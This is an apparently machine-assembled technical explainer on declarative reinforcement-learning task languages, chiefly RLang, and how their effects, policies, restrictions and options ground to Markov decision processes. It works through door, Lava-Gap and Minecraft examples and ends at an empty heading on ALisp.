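# Declarative languages for reinforcement-learning tasks and their meaning as Markov decision processes

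## What a task specification must define

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings (the environment) change and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Before learning can start, someone has to define what the agent can do, how the environment responds and how the reward is determined. Most researchers do this in ordinary program code. A smaller group has built declarative languages, in which an author states facts about the task (what each action does, what earns reward and sometimes how a sensible agent would act) and other software runs, learns from or analyses them.

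A task specification nearly always describes a Markov decision process (MDP). *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) calls the MDP "an underlying semantics" for planning under uncertainty.

### The Markov decision process

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, the paper that introduced a language of that name, write an MDP as a tuple (S, A, R, T, γ):

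- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function, gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′), the reward function, gives the number paid for that step.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of the rewards it collects. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is a candidate solution to the MDP, not part of it, though some languages let an author include one as advice.

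Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), starts from a single function p(s′, r | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* derives T by summing p over all possible rewards, and R(s, a, s′) by averaging the reward over the cases that end in s′. Averaging over next states as well gives R(s, a).

The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a door's hinge loosens a little with every push, the state must include the number of pushes as well as whether the door is closed.

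### A door with one action

Here is a task small enough to write out in full. A door starts closed. The action "push" opens it with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it closed. Opening the door gives a reward of 1.

The transition function is:

| State | Action | Probability that the door is open next | Probability that it is closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | push | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| open | push | 1 | 0 |

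The reward function is:

| State | Action | Reward if the door is open next | Reward if it is closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | push | 1 | 0 |
| open | push | 0 | – |

The dash marks a transition that never happens. The English description doesn't specify the bottom row of either table. Both tables assume that an open door stays open and gives no further reward. Sutton and Barto represent the end of an episode the same way, as entry into an absorbing state that leads only to itself and gives only zero rewards. A door that swings shut at the next push would also fit the English description, but it would be a different MDP.

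Let V be the expected return from the closed door. One push gives an average reward of 0.8, and the door is still closed one step later with probability 0.2, so V = 0.8 + 0.2γV. Therefore V = 0.8 / (1 − 0.2γ), or about 0.98 when γ is 0.9. If the author instead meant that an open door gives a reward of 1 at every step, only one cell changes, the reward for pushing a door that is already open, and V rises to about 9.8.

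The shorter form R(s, a) omits some of this information. Its value for pushing the closed door is 0.8. Every policy has the same expected return as before, but a reader can no longer tell whether the task gives a reward of 1 for opening the door or 0.8 for each push.

### Specifications and simulators

Most reinforcement-learning code contains no such table. It contains something like this:

```python
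def push(door):
    if door == "closed" and random() < 0.8:
        return "open", 1
    return door, 0
```

The function implements the same MDP. Its last line also determines what happens to an open door, though the programmer may not have noticed making that decision.

In another chapter of their textbook, *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Sutton and Barto distinguish distribution models, which list every possible outcome with its probability, from sample models, which produce one outcome at a time. For the sum of a dozen dice, a distribution model gives every possible sum and its probability, while a sample model simulates one roll and returns the sum. People use sample models because they are often much easier to build. A distribution model can also generate samples, but recovering the distribution from samples requires estimation. A user who can only call `push` on a closed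 door a thousand times will estimate the 0.8 probability with a standard error of about 0.013, and will learn nothing about states that the runs never reach.

Tasks written in Python become harder to read as the code grows. *pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022) lists the drawbacks of hard-coded environments for OpenAI Gym, a widely used interface between learning agents and simulated tasks: readers have to reverse-engineer the model from the code, the code may contain bugs, and there is no clean way to verify or reuse the model. The tool it describes generates the simulator from a declarative file. By default, the agent still sees only observations and rewards; *PDDLGym* (2020), which describes a similar tool for an older planning language, calls the Gym interface "a hard boundary" between agent and environment. The declarative file helps people and any algorithm that can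 use it directly. It can contain the same mistakes as a program, but a reader can look for them in the stated probabilities without running anything.

### Syntax, semantics and grounding

Grounding is the mapping from a piece of program text to the mathematical function it stands for. In RLang, for instance, the line `S' -> S` grounds to the transition function that gives probability 1 to staying in the same state and 0 to everything else. (Planning researchers often use "grounding" for the replacement of a rule's variables with particular objects. "Instantiation" is a less confusing name for that.)

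Syntax is the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what the expressions mean. "Push opens a closed door four times in five" and "push leaves a closed door closed with probability 0.2, and otherwise opens it" differ in syntax but have the same meaning, because both ground to the same row of the table.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (September 2026), Abel and Ho extend the distinction to the reward function itself, which they treat as syntax. On their account, a reward of 7 means nothing alone. Rewards combine into values, usually expected discounted sums, and the values rank policies. This ranking, a preference over ways of behaving, is what the rewards mean. Changing the reward for the door from 1 to 2 doubles every value but doesn't change the ranking, so both reward functions have the same meaning.

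Some rewrites that preserve meaning are much harder to spot. Abel and Ho give the example of potential-based shaping, a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. With Φ(open) = 5, Φ(closed) = 0 and γ = 0.9, the reward for opening the door becomes 5.5, and each later push at the open door brings a penalty of 0.5. Discounted back to the moment of opening, the endless series of penalties adds up to 4.5, which exactly cancels the bonus added for opening the door. The expected return from the closed door is still about 0.98, though a reader comparing the two reward tables cell by cell would take them for different tasks.

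Conversely, the same reward table can favour quite different behaviour. If the agent gains a second action, "pull", that shuts the door without penalty, and the reward for opening stays at 1, the best policy is to open and shut the door forever, collecting 1 each time it opens. Abel and Ho describe the same problem with a runner who wants to beat yesterday's time and doesn't mind getting slower. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) compares the reward function to a program, with the MDP as its input and the policy as its output. Adding "pull" changes the input, so the same program produces an unintended policy. A precise grounding determines which functions a text stands for, but not whether those functions favour the intended behaviour. For some preferences over policies, no reward that depends only on the current step can express them.

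### Conditions for a valid MDP

A text can also ground to tables that do not form an MDP at all. With finitely many states and actions, a valid MDP with a usable objective has to meet these conditions:

- For each state and each action available there, the probabilities of the next states are non-negative and sum to 1. An author who writes only "push opens the door with probability 0.8" has left 0.2 unassigned, and languages disagree about where it goes.
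- Every state has at least one available action. The formal definition in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) requires a non-empty set of actions in each state, and lets the set vary from state to state. A can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's chapter, for example, may recharge only when its battery is low.
- The expected return is finite. Bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 guarantee this, and Guestrin and colleagues assume both. A constant reward of 1 then adds up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

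Taitler and colleagues treat a state with no available actions as terminal and stop the simulation there. Replacing that state with an absorbing state that gives zero reward satisfies the requirement that every state have an available action, and it doesn't change the return.

RLang's definition allows γ to equal 1, in which case whether the return is finite depends on the task. In the original door example, the probability that the door is still closed after n pushes is 0.2ⁿ, which approaches 0, and the expected return is exactly 1. If an open door instead gives a reward of 1 at every step, the undiscounted return is infinite, even though every row of transition probabilities still sums to 1 and every state still has an action. A program can check row sums and available actions one state at a time, but to check whether an undiscounted return is finite, it has to examine the task's long-run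 behavior.

### States made of several variables

Ten doors, each open or closed, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so a full transition table for one action has over a million entries, too many to write by hand. A specification can instead use a factored state, which is described by several variables, each with its own transition rule.

The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Six variables describe the state. The robot's location and the lab's tidiness have five values each, and the other four variables are yes-or-no facts about coffee and mail, so there are 400 states. The full table for one action, moving counterclockwise, has 160,000 entries, while separate rules for the six variables need 66 numbers.

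The probability of a whole next state is the product of the probabilities for its variables:

T(s, a, s′) = T₁(s, a, s′₁) × T₂(s, a, s′₂) × … × Tₙ(s, a, s′ₙ)

The saving comes from rules that depend on only a few variables. Guestrin and colleagues use a ring of computers in which each machine's chance of working at the next step depends on its own condition, one neighbour's condition and whether the administrator reboots it. Without a reboot, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour is up and 0.475 if the neighbour is down. This rule stays the same size as the ring grows. Finding the best policy can still be very hard, because an exact solution may need a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines.

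Multiplying the variables' separate probabilities is correct only if the variables change independently given the current state and action. In one variant of the coffee robot, leaving the hallway spills the coffee with probability 0.3, and a robot that loses its coffee also drops its mail half the time. The chance of losing the coffee is therefore 0.3, and the chance of losing the mail is 0.15. Multiplying would give a probability of 0.7 × 0.15, about 0.1, for keeping the coffee and losing the mail, which cannot happen in this task. Making the rule for the mail depend on the new value of the coffee variable fixes the error.

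### Continuous states

A table cannot list every transition when a state variable is a real number. If the door's state is its angle and a push swings it 10 degrees further, the effect is a point prediction, meaning that from angle θ the next angle is θ + 10 with certainty. Over a finite set of states, a point prediction is a table row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) writes deterministic motion this way, and its method requires finite sets of states and actions. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use the same formula, in which T is 1 if s′ equals the predicted value and 0 otherwise, in RLang, where a state may be a vector of real numbers.

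When the angle is continuous, that formula cannot be a probability density, because a density must integrate to 1 and a function that is 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere integrates to 0. Reading the formula as the probability of each exact angle works for this push, but fails if the push has any continuous noise, because every exact angle then has probability zero.

A probability measure covers both cases because it assigns probabilities to sets of next states. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the standard definition of a stochastic kernel, the general form of a transition function. A kernel supplies one probability measure for each condition the process can be in, and the probability of any fixed set must vary measurably with that condition (a technical requirement that allows averaging). For the certain push, the measure is a point mass, which gives a set of angles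 probability 1 if it contains θ + 10 and 0 otherwise. If the push fails one time in five, the measure puts 0.8 on θ + 10 and 0.2 on θ. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) assumes densities so that it can work with ordinary functions, but notes that the existence of an optimal policy does not depend on them.

### The languages and what sets them apart

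RLang is a natural starting point because it has constructs for policies and every part of an MDP, and a program can leave any of them incomplete. In the comparison by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, the other languages for advising learning agents each cover only some of these parts. PPDDL, the probabilistic extension of the planning language PDDL, and RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, are both meant for specifying complete tasks. A PPDDL action lists its joint outcomes, which suits the spilled coffee example, while RDDL gives each variable its own rule, which suits the ring of computers. *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (2023) describes RDDL as the preferred format of the international probabilistic planning competition.

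PRISM belongs with them because it comes with a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a stated property holds. Reward machines and temporal logics add memory for tasks such as "open the door, then return to the desk", where the reward depends on what happened earlier. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) presents both formalisms as intuitive and expressive ways to specify tasks with temporal structure. Language models can now draft specifications from plain English, and these drafts have to fill in what the English left out, such as the open-door row.

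## RLang: how effects become transition and reward functions

People who train learning agents often know something useful about the task in advance, such as that the agent should not walk into lava. Usually the person who writes the learning algorithm also codes this knowledge by hand, in whatever form suits that algorithm. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues designed RLang to separate the two jobs. A user writes facts about the task in RLang, a parser turns them into a model that any learning algorithm can query, and the algorithm's designer decides how to use the answers.

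An author can describe a single action and leave the agent to learn the rest. If an algorithm queries a case that the program does not cover, the parsed model returns "unknown". RLang is still in use. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a language model writes RLang policies, and a learning agent trains on the behaviour they produce.

RLang describes the environment with effects. An effect is a named block of statements about the next state, the reward or both. It grounds to a reward function R and a transition function T. Both are partial, so they may have no value for some inputs. An appendix to the paper gives the grounding of each kind of statement.

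### Naming parts of the state

RLang treats a state as a vector of numbers. A factor is a named slice of that vector, a feature is a quantity computed from the state, and a proposition is true or false in each state. `S` and `A` stand for the current state and action. A prime after a name gives its value in the next state. The door from the previous section, with 0 for closed and 1 for open, needs only a few declarations:

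```
Factor door := S[0]
Action push := 0
Proposition is_open := door == 1
```

Here `is_open` refers to the door before the action and `is_open'` to the door afterwards.

The names have no effect on the grounding. One of the paper's examples comes from a simplified, two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials and crafts tools. A feature called `number_of_axes`, intended to count the axes the agent could build, adds the number of pieces of wood and iron. Elsewhere in the paper, building an axe requires at least one piece of each. An agent with three pieces of wood and no iron can build no axes, but the feature has the value 3.

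### Predictions about the whole state

The simplest statements are point predictions, with T(s, a, s′) equal to 1 for one next state and 0 for all others. (The appendix puts the next state first and writes T(s′, a, s), but the function is the same.)

| Statement | What it predicts | T(s, a, s′) is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| `S' -> S` | nothing changes | s′ = s |
| `S' -> start` | the next state is a fixed state, here one named `start` | s′ = start |
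| `S' -> S + [1, 0]` | a formula e gives the next state | s′ = e(s, a) |

Writing `S' -> S` is different from writing nothing, which leaves the next state unknown.

The computed prediction can fall outside the state space. In Lava-Gap, a test task in the paper, an agent crosses a 6 × 6 grid with four lava pits to reach a goal. The formula `S + [1, 0]` moves the agent one square along the x axis, and at x = 6 it gives a square that does not exist. No state s′ equals that square, so T is 0 for every next state and the row sums to 0. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that e always return a state. The programmer has to meet that requirement, usually by adding a condition for the edge.

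### Predictions about one factor

An author can also predict one factor at a time. Write φ(s) for the factor's value in state s. A statement such as `door' -> 1` then grounds to a smaller function:

T_φ(s, a, φ(s′)) = 1 if φ(s′) = e(s, a), and 0 otherwise.

If the program predicts non-overlapping factors that together make up the state vector, the full transition function is the product of the factors' individual transition functions. In Lava-Gap the state consists of the coordinates x and y, and the paper's program predicts both for every action. For "up" it has `x' -> x + 1` and `y' -> y`. Without `y' -> y`, the new y would be unknown, and so would the full next state, because RLang doesn't assume that an unmentioned factor stays the same.

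Values that are valid separately may combine into an impossible state. Lava-Gap has a wall at (3, 1). From (2, 1), increasing x and keeping y gives x = 3 and y = 1. Each value is valid, but together they put the agent inside the wall. The product gives this outcome probability 1 unless a condition rules it out.

The printed grammar also allows more than the semantics covers. It accepts any name on the left of a prediction, including a feature's, so `number_of_axes' -> 2` is grammatical. But the appendix defines groundings only for the whole state and its factors, and that statement does not determine a next state because several combinations of wood and iron add up to 2.

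### Probabilities and the unknown remainder

A probabilistic effect lists predictions with their probabilities. The door's behaviour becomes:

```
Effect push_door:
    if door == 0 and A == push:
        door' -> 1 with P(0.8)
        or door' -> 0 with P(0.2)
```

If prediction i has probability pᵢ and grounds to Tᵢ, the whole statement grounds to the weighted sum

T(s, a, s′) = p₁T₁(s, a, s′) + p₂T₂(s, a, s′) + …

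The probabilities must be non-negative and sum to at most 1. For a closed door, this program gives the corresponding row of the transition table in the previous section.

If the author deletes the last line, RLang assigns the remaining 0.2 to "unknown". (In PPDDL, as *Probabilistic Effects* explains, missing probability means that nothing changes.) The weighted sum now gives T(closed, push, closed) = 0, but the true probability that the door stays closed could be anything from 0 to 0.2. In general, when a statement leaves probability unassigned, its T is a lower bound on the true probability of each next state, and T plus the unassigned amount is an upper bound. The gap matters little for the door, because the expected return, about 0.98 in the previous section, could rise to 1 at most. However, an algorithm that treated the zero as an impossibility would have a transition row that sums to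 0.8 instead of 1.

Lava-Gap shows why the choice between factors and whole states matters once probabilities enter. Each action fails with probability 1/3 and then moves the agent to a random neighbouring square. Suppose that the agent is away from walls and edges and that a failure chooses evenly among the four neighbours. If the agent tries to increase x, then:

- x goes up with probability 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4, goes down with probability 1/12 and stays the same with probability 1/6.
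- y goes up with probability 1/12, goes down with probability 1/12 and stays the same with probability 5/6.

If an author put these correct numbers into separate rules for x and y, multiplying them would give a probability of 5/6 × 1/6, about 0.14, that both coordinates change (a diagonal move), and the same probability that neither changes. Both outcomes are impossible, because every action moves the agent exactly one square horizontally or vertically. This is the same error as multiplying the probabilities for the coffee and the mail in the previous section.

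Predicting the whole state avoids this problem. The line `S' -> S + [1, 0] with P(0.75)` is true away from walls and edges, even if the program leaves the other 0.25 unassigned. The program in the paper instead predicts the intended move with certainty. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues present this prediction as what happens in most cases, and the agent that uses it keeps learning from experience.

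### Conditions

An `if`-`elif`-`else` block divides the possible transitions (s, a, s′) into sets that do not overlap. Each transition belongs to the first branch whose condition it meets, and that branch supplies its probability or its reward. If there is no `else`, a transition that meets none of the conditions has no value. The paper's Lava-Gap program uses such a block to handle walls:

```
Effect dynamics:
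    if at_wall:
        S' -> S
    else:
        -> moving_effect
```

The last line refers to another effect, which predicts x and y. The printed program doesn't define `at_wall`, but its value must depend on the action as well as the state. If it were an ordinary proposition, true whenever the agent stood beside a wall, the agent could never step away from the wall.

A condition can mention the next state, which lets an author reward an outcome instead of an attempt:

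```
Effect opening_reward:
    if door == 0 and door' == 1:
        Reward 1
    else:
        Reward 0
```

This grounds to the same reward table as in the previous section. Two small edits would change the task. Moving `Reward 1` out of the `if` block would give the reward at every step. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues do this deliberately in another example, placing a penalty of 0.1 outside the condition for moving left so that it applies to every action. Replacing the whole condition with `door == 1` would give the reward for each step that begins with the door open.

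The Lava-Gap reward appears to have this last form. The program gives −1 if `in_lava` holds, 1 if `at_goal` holds and 0 otherwise, with no primes. If these names are ordinary propositions, they describe the state before the action. The real task gives −1 for falling into lava and 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends there, so no step begins in either place. An agent that plans with the program will still avoid the lava, since entering it leads to a penalty one step later. But the program's effects don't end the episode, so in the model they define, an agent can step off the goal and back forever, collecting 1 every second step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the return from the goal is 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, while the real task gives 1 once. RLang has a separate `Goal` declaration for terminating states, which the printed program doesn't use. Writing `in_lava'`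 and `at_goal'` would put each reward on the right step, though the author would still have to mark where the episode ends.

Conditions on the next state are also useful in predictions. In the coffee example, they let the rule for the mail depend on whether the robot will still have its coffee. By the appendix's definitions, an author could write:

```
coffee' -> 0 with P(0.3)
or coffee' -> 1 with P(0.7)
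if coffee' == 0:
    mail' -> 0 with P(0.5)
    or mail' -> mail with P(0.5)
else:
    mail' -> mail
```

The product for keeping the coffee and losing the mail is now 0.7 × 0 = 0, as it should be, and the product for losing both is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The same freedom allows an invalid row, however:

```
if door' == 1:
    door' -> 1
else:
    door' -> 0
```

When an effect's branches do not overlap, each transition has only one value, but the values for one state and action may not add up to 1. For example, the rule "if the door will be open, it will be open, and otherwise it will be closed" is trivially true in English. As an effect, its first branch gives probability 1 to the open door and its `else` branch gives probability 1 to the closed door, so the probabilities for that state and action sum to 2. It is safer to condition a factor's prediction only on the current state, the action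 and the next values of other factors, with no two factors depending on each other's next values.

### Adding rewards

A large program consists of many effects, and an author combines them by reference. The effect named `main` defines the model that the learning algorithm receives. If `main` refers to several effects, its reward is the sum of theirs:

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(s, a, s′)

The sum includes every referenced effect that specifies a reward for that transition. Summing suits rewards that come from separate sources, such as a bonus for finishing and a penalty for each step, but the program's author has to make sure each source is counted only once.

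Suppose each push costs effort:

```
Effect effort:
    if A == push:
        Reward -0.5
```

Suppose one colleague writes an effect for the door, another writes one for the robot's battery, and both include `-> effort`. Each effect is correct alone, but when `main` refers to both, each adds −0.5, so the penalty for a push is 1 instead of the intended 0.5. Suppose also that opening the door gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can wait without penalty. With the intended penalty, the expected return from pushing until the door opens is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), about 0.37, so pushing is worthwhile. With the doubled penalty, it is about −0.24, and the best policy is to leave the door closed.

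The result of writing `-> effort` twice in `main` itself is slightly less clear. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues give the sum for "a collection of effect references" but index it by a set of effects, and a set contains each member only once. If the sum includes a term for each reference, which is the more natural reading, the agent incurs the penalty twice here too.

Rewards have no equivalent of the unknown remainder. If one effect specifies a step penalty of 0.1 and the others specify no reward, a learning algorithm receives the sum, −0.1, as the reward for the step, whether the program describes the whole reward or only the step penalty. If no effect specifies a reward, the formula gives an empty sum, which is 0 by convention, but the parsed model is supposed to return "unknown" where the program has no information. The Lava-Gap program avoids this ambiguity by specifying `Reward 0` in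 its `else` branch.

### Adding transitions

Transition probabilities add as well:

T(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Tᵢ(s, a, s′)

Adding probabilities is riskier than adding rewards, because the result may not be a distribution. The appendix therefore attaches two conditions. Let Nᵢ(s, a) be the set of next states to which effect i gives a positive probability. The references are well-defined if, for every state and action:

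- no next state belongs to all of the sets Nᵢ(s, a) at once, so that their joint intersection is empty, and
- the summed probabilities of all next states add up to at most 1.

The rule works as intended when effects supply different parts of one distribution. One effect might predict that a push opens the door with probability 0.8, and another that the door stays closed with probability 0.2. The sets do not overlap, and the total is 1. Other cases come out less well. This table applies the two conditions to a push at a closed door:

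| Predictions in the referenced effects | Joint intersection | Total probability | Well-defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open 0.8; closed 0.2 | empty | 1 | yes |
| open 1; closed 1 | empty | 2 | no |
| open 1; open 1 | {open} | 2 | no |
| open 0.4; open 0.4 | {open} | 0.8 | no |
| open 0.4; open 0.4; no prediction | empty | 0.8 | yes |
| open 0.8 (a single reference) | {open} | 0.8 | no |

The rule correctly rejects a program in which one effect gives an open door probability 1 and another gives a closed door probability 1. But it also rejects two effects that agree. If both give an open door probability 1, the probabilities add up to 2. The same happens whenever two effects each give a complete distribution for the same state and action. A programmer who splits a program into modules therefore has to ensure that no two modules fully cover the same case.

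The pair of 0.4 predictions is more troubling, because adding an effect that predicts nothing turns an invalid program into a valid one. On their own, the two effects fail because both give the open door a positive probability. The third effect contributes an empty set of states, so the intersection of all three sets is empty. The total probability is still 0.8, so the combination is now well-defined and the door opens with probability 0.8.

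Effects without predictions are common. In the Lava-Gap program, `main` refers to `dynamics` and `reward`, and `reward` contains only rewards. Any program laid out this way has an empty joint intersection for every state and action, whatever its other effects contain. It therefore always satisfies the condition on intersections, leaving only the limit on total probability.

Ignoring effects that make no prediction would not be enough, although the formula for rewards already does something similar. Suppose three effects describe where a robot may slip. One gives 0.15 each to north and east, another gives 0.15 each to east and south, and the last gives 0.15 each to south and north. Every pair overlaps, but no direction appears in all three, so the joint intersection is empty. The total is 0.9, and the rule accepts this sum even though it counts each direction twice.

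Requiring every pair of sets to be disjoint, so that Nᵢ(s, a) ∩ Nⱼ(s, a) = ∅ whenever i ≠ j, would repair these cases. Each next state would then get its probability from at most one effect, and adding an effect without predictions would not change whether the condition holds. The result would also no longer depend on how effects are grouped. Under the published condition, two overlapping effects fail if an author first combines them in a separate effect, but pass if `main` lists them next to a reward effect. With pairwise disjointness, both arrangements fail.

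The last row of the table suggests that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues meant pairwise disjointness. With a single reference, the joint intersection is that effect's own set, which is not empty if the effect predicts anything. Read literally, the condition therefore fails for any lone reference to an effect with a prediction, including the reference to `moving_effect` in the paper's Lava-Gap program. A lone reference satisfies the pairwise version because there is no other effect for it to overlap with.

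Requiring pairwise disjointness would still reject two effects that agree. To accept them, a language could take the larger of the stated probabilities for each next state instead of their sum, then check that the results add up to at most 1. Two certain predictions of an open door would total 1 and pass, while a certain open door and a certain closed door would total 2 and fail. Where the sets don't overlap, the larger value equals the sum, so every combination that passes the pairwise test would keep its meaning. The rule also fits treating an incomplete T as a lower bound, because two lower bounds on the same probability combine by taking the larger. However, two predictions of 0.4 for the same state would combine to 0.4, even if the author meant them as separate causes, such as a push and a gust of wind. The author would then have to calculate and state the combined probability. That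 seems reasonable, since it depends on how the causes interact, which neither effect specifies.

### Effects on different factors

In another of the paper's examples, a `main` effect refers to a movement effect, which changes the agent's position, and a crafting effect, which typically changes its inventory. These effects shouldn't be combined by addition, because a prediction about position is compatible with every possible inventory. If the two effects are treated as predictions about whole states, their sets of next states overlap and the total exceeds 1.

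For example, an agent faces two doors, each described by its own effect. The agent pushes the closed left door, which opens with probability 0.8. At the same time, the open right door blows shut with probability 0.3.

| Left door next | Right door next | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.56 |
| open | closed | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.24 |
| closed | open | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.14 |
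| closed | closed | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.06 |

The sums total 4, while the products total 1 and are the right probabilities if the wind doesn't depend on the push.

The appendix uses a product for factors and a sum for references, but its rule for references includes only sums. The two operations are compatible if the parser works in stages. It would first gather the predictions for each factor from all the effects and add them, subject to the tests for overlap and total probability. It would then multiply the results across factors. This agrees with the main text, which describes `main` as grounding to a "partial factored world model".

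The factors' probabilities can be multiplied together only when every factor has a rule. If a program has a rule for the left door but not the right one, the probability of each whole next state is unknown, but the left door still opens with probability 0.8. A parser that stores one function for each factor keeps that information, which would be lost if it stored only a function over whole states.

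Statements about the whole state need more care, because they also apply to any factor added later. In a version of Lava-Gap with a battery, an author might keep `S' -> S` for an agent that walks into a wall and add an effect with `battery' -> battery - 1`. The first statement now also means that the battery's charge stays the same, so the two effects contradict each other whenever the agent hits a wall. The author meant `x' -> x` and `y' -> y`, which were equivalent to `S' -> S` when the state contained only the position.

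### Checking a program

The language's code repository, brownirl's *RLang v0.2.5*, uses ANTLR to generate its parser from a grammar and keeps the groundings in a separate directory of Python code. The README explains how to install, build and test the software, but does not list which of the appendix's conditions the software enforces. Anyone whose program relies on those conditions should test a small program that breaks each one.

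When probabilities are plain numbers, as in the paper's examples, a parser can check their sum as it reads each statement. Overlap between effects is harder to check because it depends on which conditions hold in which states. For Lava-Gap, a program could try all four actions on each of the 36 squares, at most 144 cases. Trying every case is infeasible for the two-dimensional Minecraft task, where the state includes a 10 × 10 map with 22 possible entries for each square.

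RLang also lets an author define names in Python and list them in a vocabulary file, from which RLang programs can import them. This is meant for observations such as camera images, where simple arithmetic on the state vector cannot express a fact like "the agent is at a wall". The Python definition can be a function learned by a neural network. In that case the line `if at_wall:` looks the same as before, but a reader cannot tell from the RLang text alone which states the branch applies to.

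## RLang: policies, options and learning from an incomplete specification

Effects describe how the environment responds, while RLang's other main constructs describe what the agent should do. Both can be incomplete. For example, a program's author may know the right action at a workbench but have no advice for anywhere else. The learner has to combine this partial advice with its own experience.

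### Policies

The basic statement is `Execute`. The line `Execute push` grounds to a policy that gives one action probability 1:

π(s, a) = 1 if a = push, and 0 otherwise.

If the name after `Execute` belongs to another policy, the statement takes over that policy's probabilities. Conditions work as they do in effects, so the first branch whose condition holds supplies the value. For example:

```
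Policy open_door:
    if door == 0:
        Execute push
```

No branch covers an open door, so the policy there is unknown.

A probabilistic policy is a weighted sum, π(s, a) = p₁π₁(s, a) + p₂π₂(s, a) + …, and the weights of a complete policy total 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Physics-Informed Symbolic Program Priors for Zero-Shot Wireless Indoor Navigation* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives a random policy for a robot that moves forward, turns left or turns right with probability 0.33 each, which leaves 1% of cases unspecified. The learner could rescale the three probabilities to total 1 or choose an action itself in the remaining cases, and here it hardly matters which. It would matter a great deal for a policy consisting only of `Execute push with P(0.5)`, because rescaling would turn it into "always push", while the other approach would let the learner choose the action half the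 time.

Branch order can also change the meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* prints a policy for a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. If a locked door is directly ahead, the agent toggles it, whether or not it has the key. If a door is in view but no key is, the agent walks to the door. According to a comment beside that branch, the agent already holds the key, but the condition doesn't test for it. As printed, an agent that sees the door before the key will walk to the door and toggle it until time runs out, because the door stays locked and the same view always produces the same action. The listing is condensed, and the full policy may include the missing test.

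### Action restrictions

An `ActionRestriction` grounds to a set F(s) of actions that the agent must not take in state s. In an example by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, the agent may not move up when the square above it contains lava.

The grammar permits restrictions that together forbid every action in a state. In a corridor with lava at its east end, for example, one rule might forbid stepping into the lava, another walking into the north and south walls, and a third going back west because it wastes time. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they leave the agent no action in the last square before the lava, and a valid MDP needs at least one action in every state. Software could stop with an error, or it could end the episode there or ignore the restrictions, which would give two different tasks.

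A restriction can also contradict a policy. If a policy gives `push` probability 1 and a restriction forbids it, removing `push` leaves a total probability of 0, so the remaining probabilities cannot be rescaled to sum to 1.

The program by Li and colleagues contains a less obvious case. Their robot looks for a radio transmitter inside a building and chooses among 36 directions, the multiples of 10 degrees from −170 to 180. If the signal has weakened since the last move, the robot should turn back. The printed rule selects angles between ν − 190 and ν − 170, where ν is the direction of the last move. For ν = 90 this correctly gives −100 to −80. For ν = −90 it gives −280 to −260, a range that contains none of the 36 directions, and the same happens for every negative ν. The rule therefore works only if the software treats angles 360 degrees apart as equal.

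Li and colleagues also reverse the meaning of `ActionRestriction`. Their version returns the actions the robot may take, while RLang's semantics defines the actions it may not take. Under the original semantics, the same block would forbid the directions they want to allow.

### Options

An option is a course of action that can last several steps, such as "go to the workbench". Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use the standard definition, a triple (I, π, β):

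- I, the initiation set, contains the states where the option may start.
- π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs.
- β(s) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state s.

RLang writes these as `init`, `Execute` and `until`. The stopping condition is either true or false, so β is always 1 or 0.

The RLang program for two-dimensional Minecraft has seven options. Three of them, for building a plank, a stick and a ladder, repeat the action `use` until the new item appears. The other four take the agent to one of three workshops or collect wood. The program gives only the starting and stopping conditions for these four, so the agent has to learn their policies.

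Collecting wood stops when the amount of wood has risen by at least 1. This condition depends on the last transition and can't be determined from the current inventory alone, so strictly, β has to depend on the previous state too, or the state has to include the previous inventory.

Some of the complete options might also never stop. The plank and stick options both start when the agent has some wood and is at workshop 1, and both execute `use`. If `use` makes only planks there, the stick option will keep running after the wood has run out. The ladder option can start anywhere once the agent has a stick and a plank, although the task requires the right workshop for each item. An agent that starts it in an open field will repeat `use` indefinitely, unless the software puts a time limit on options. All three fit the definition of an option, which doesn't require a reachable stopping condition.

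### Choice points in ALisp

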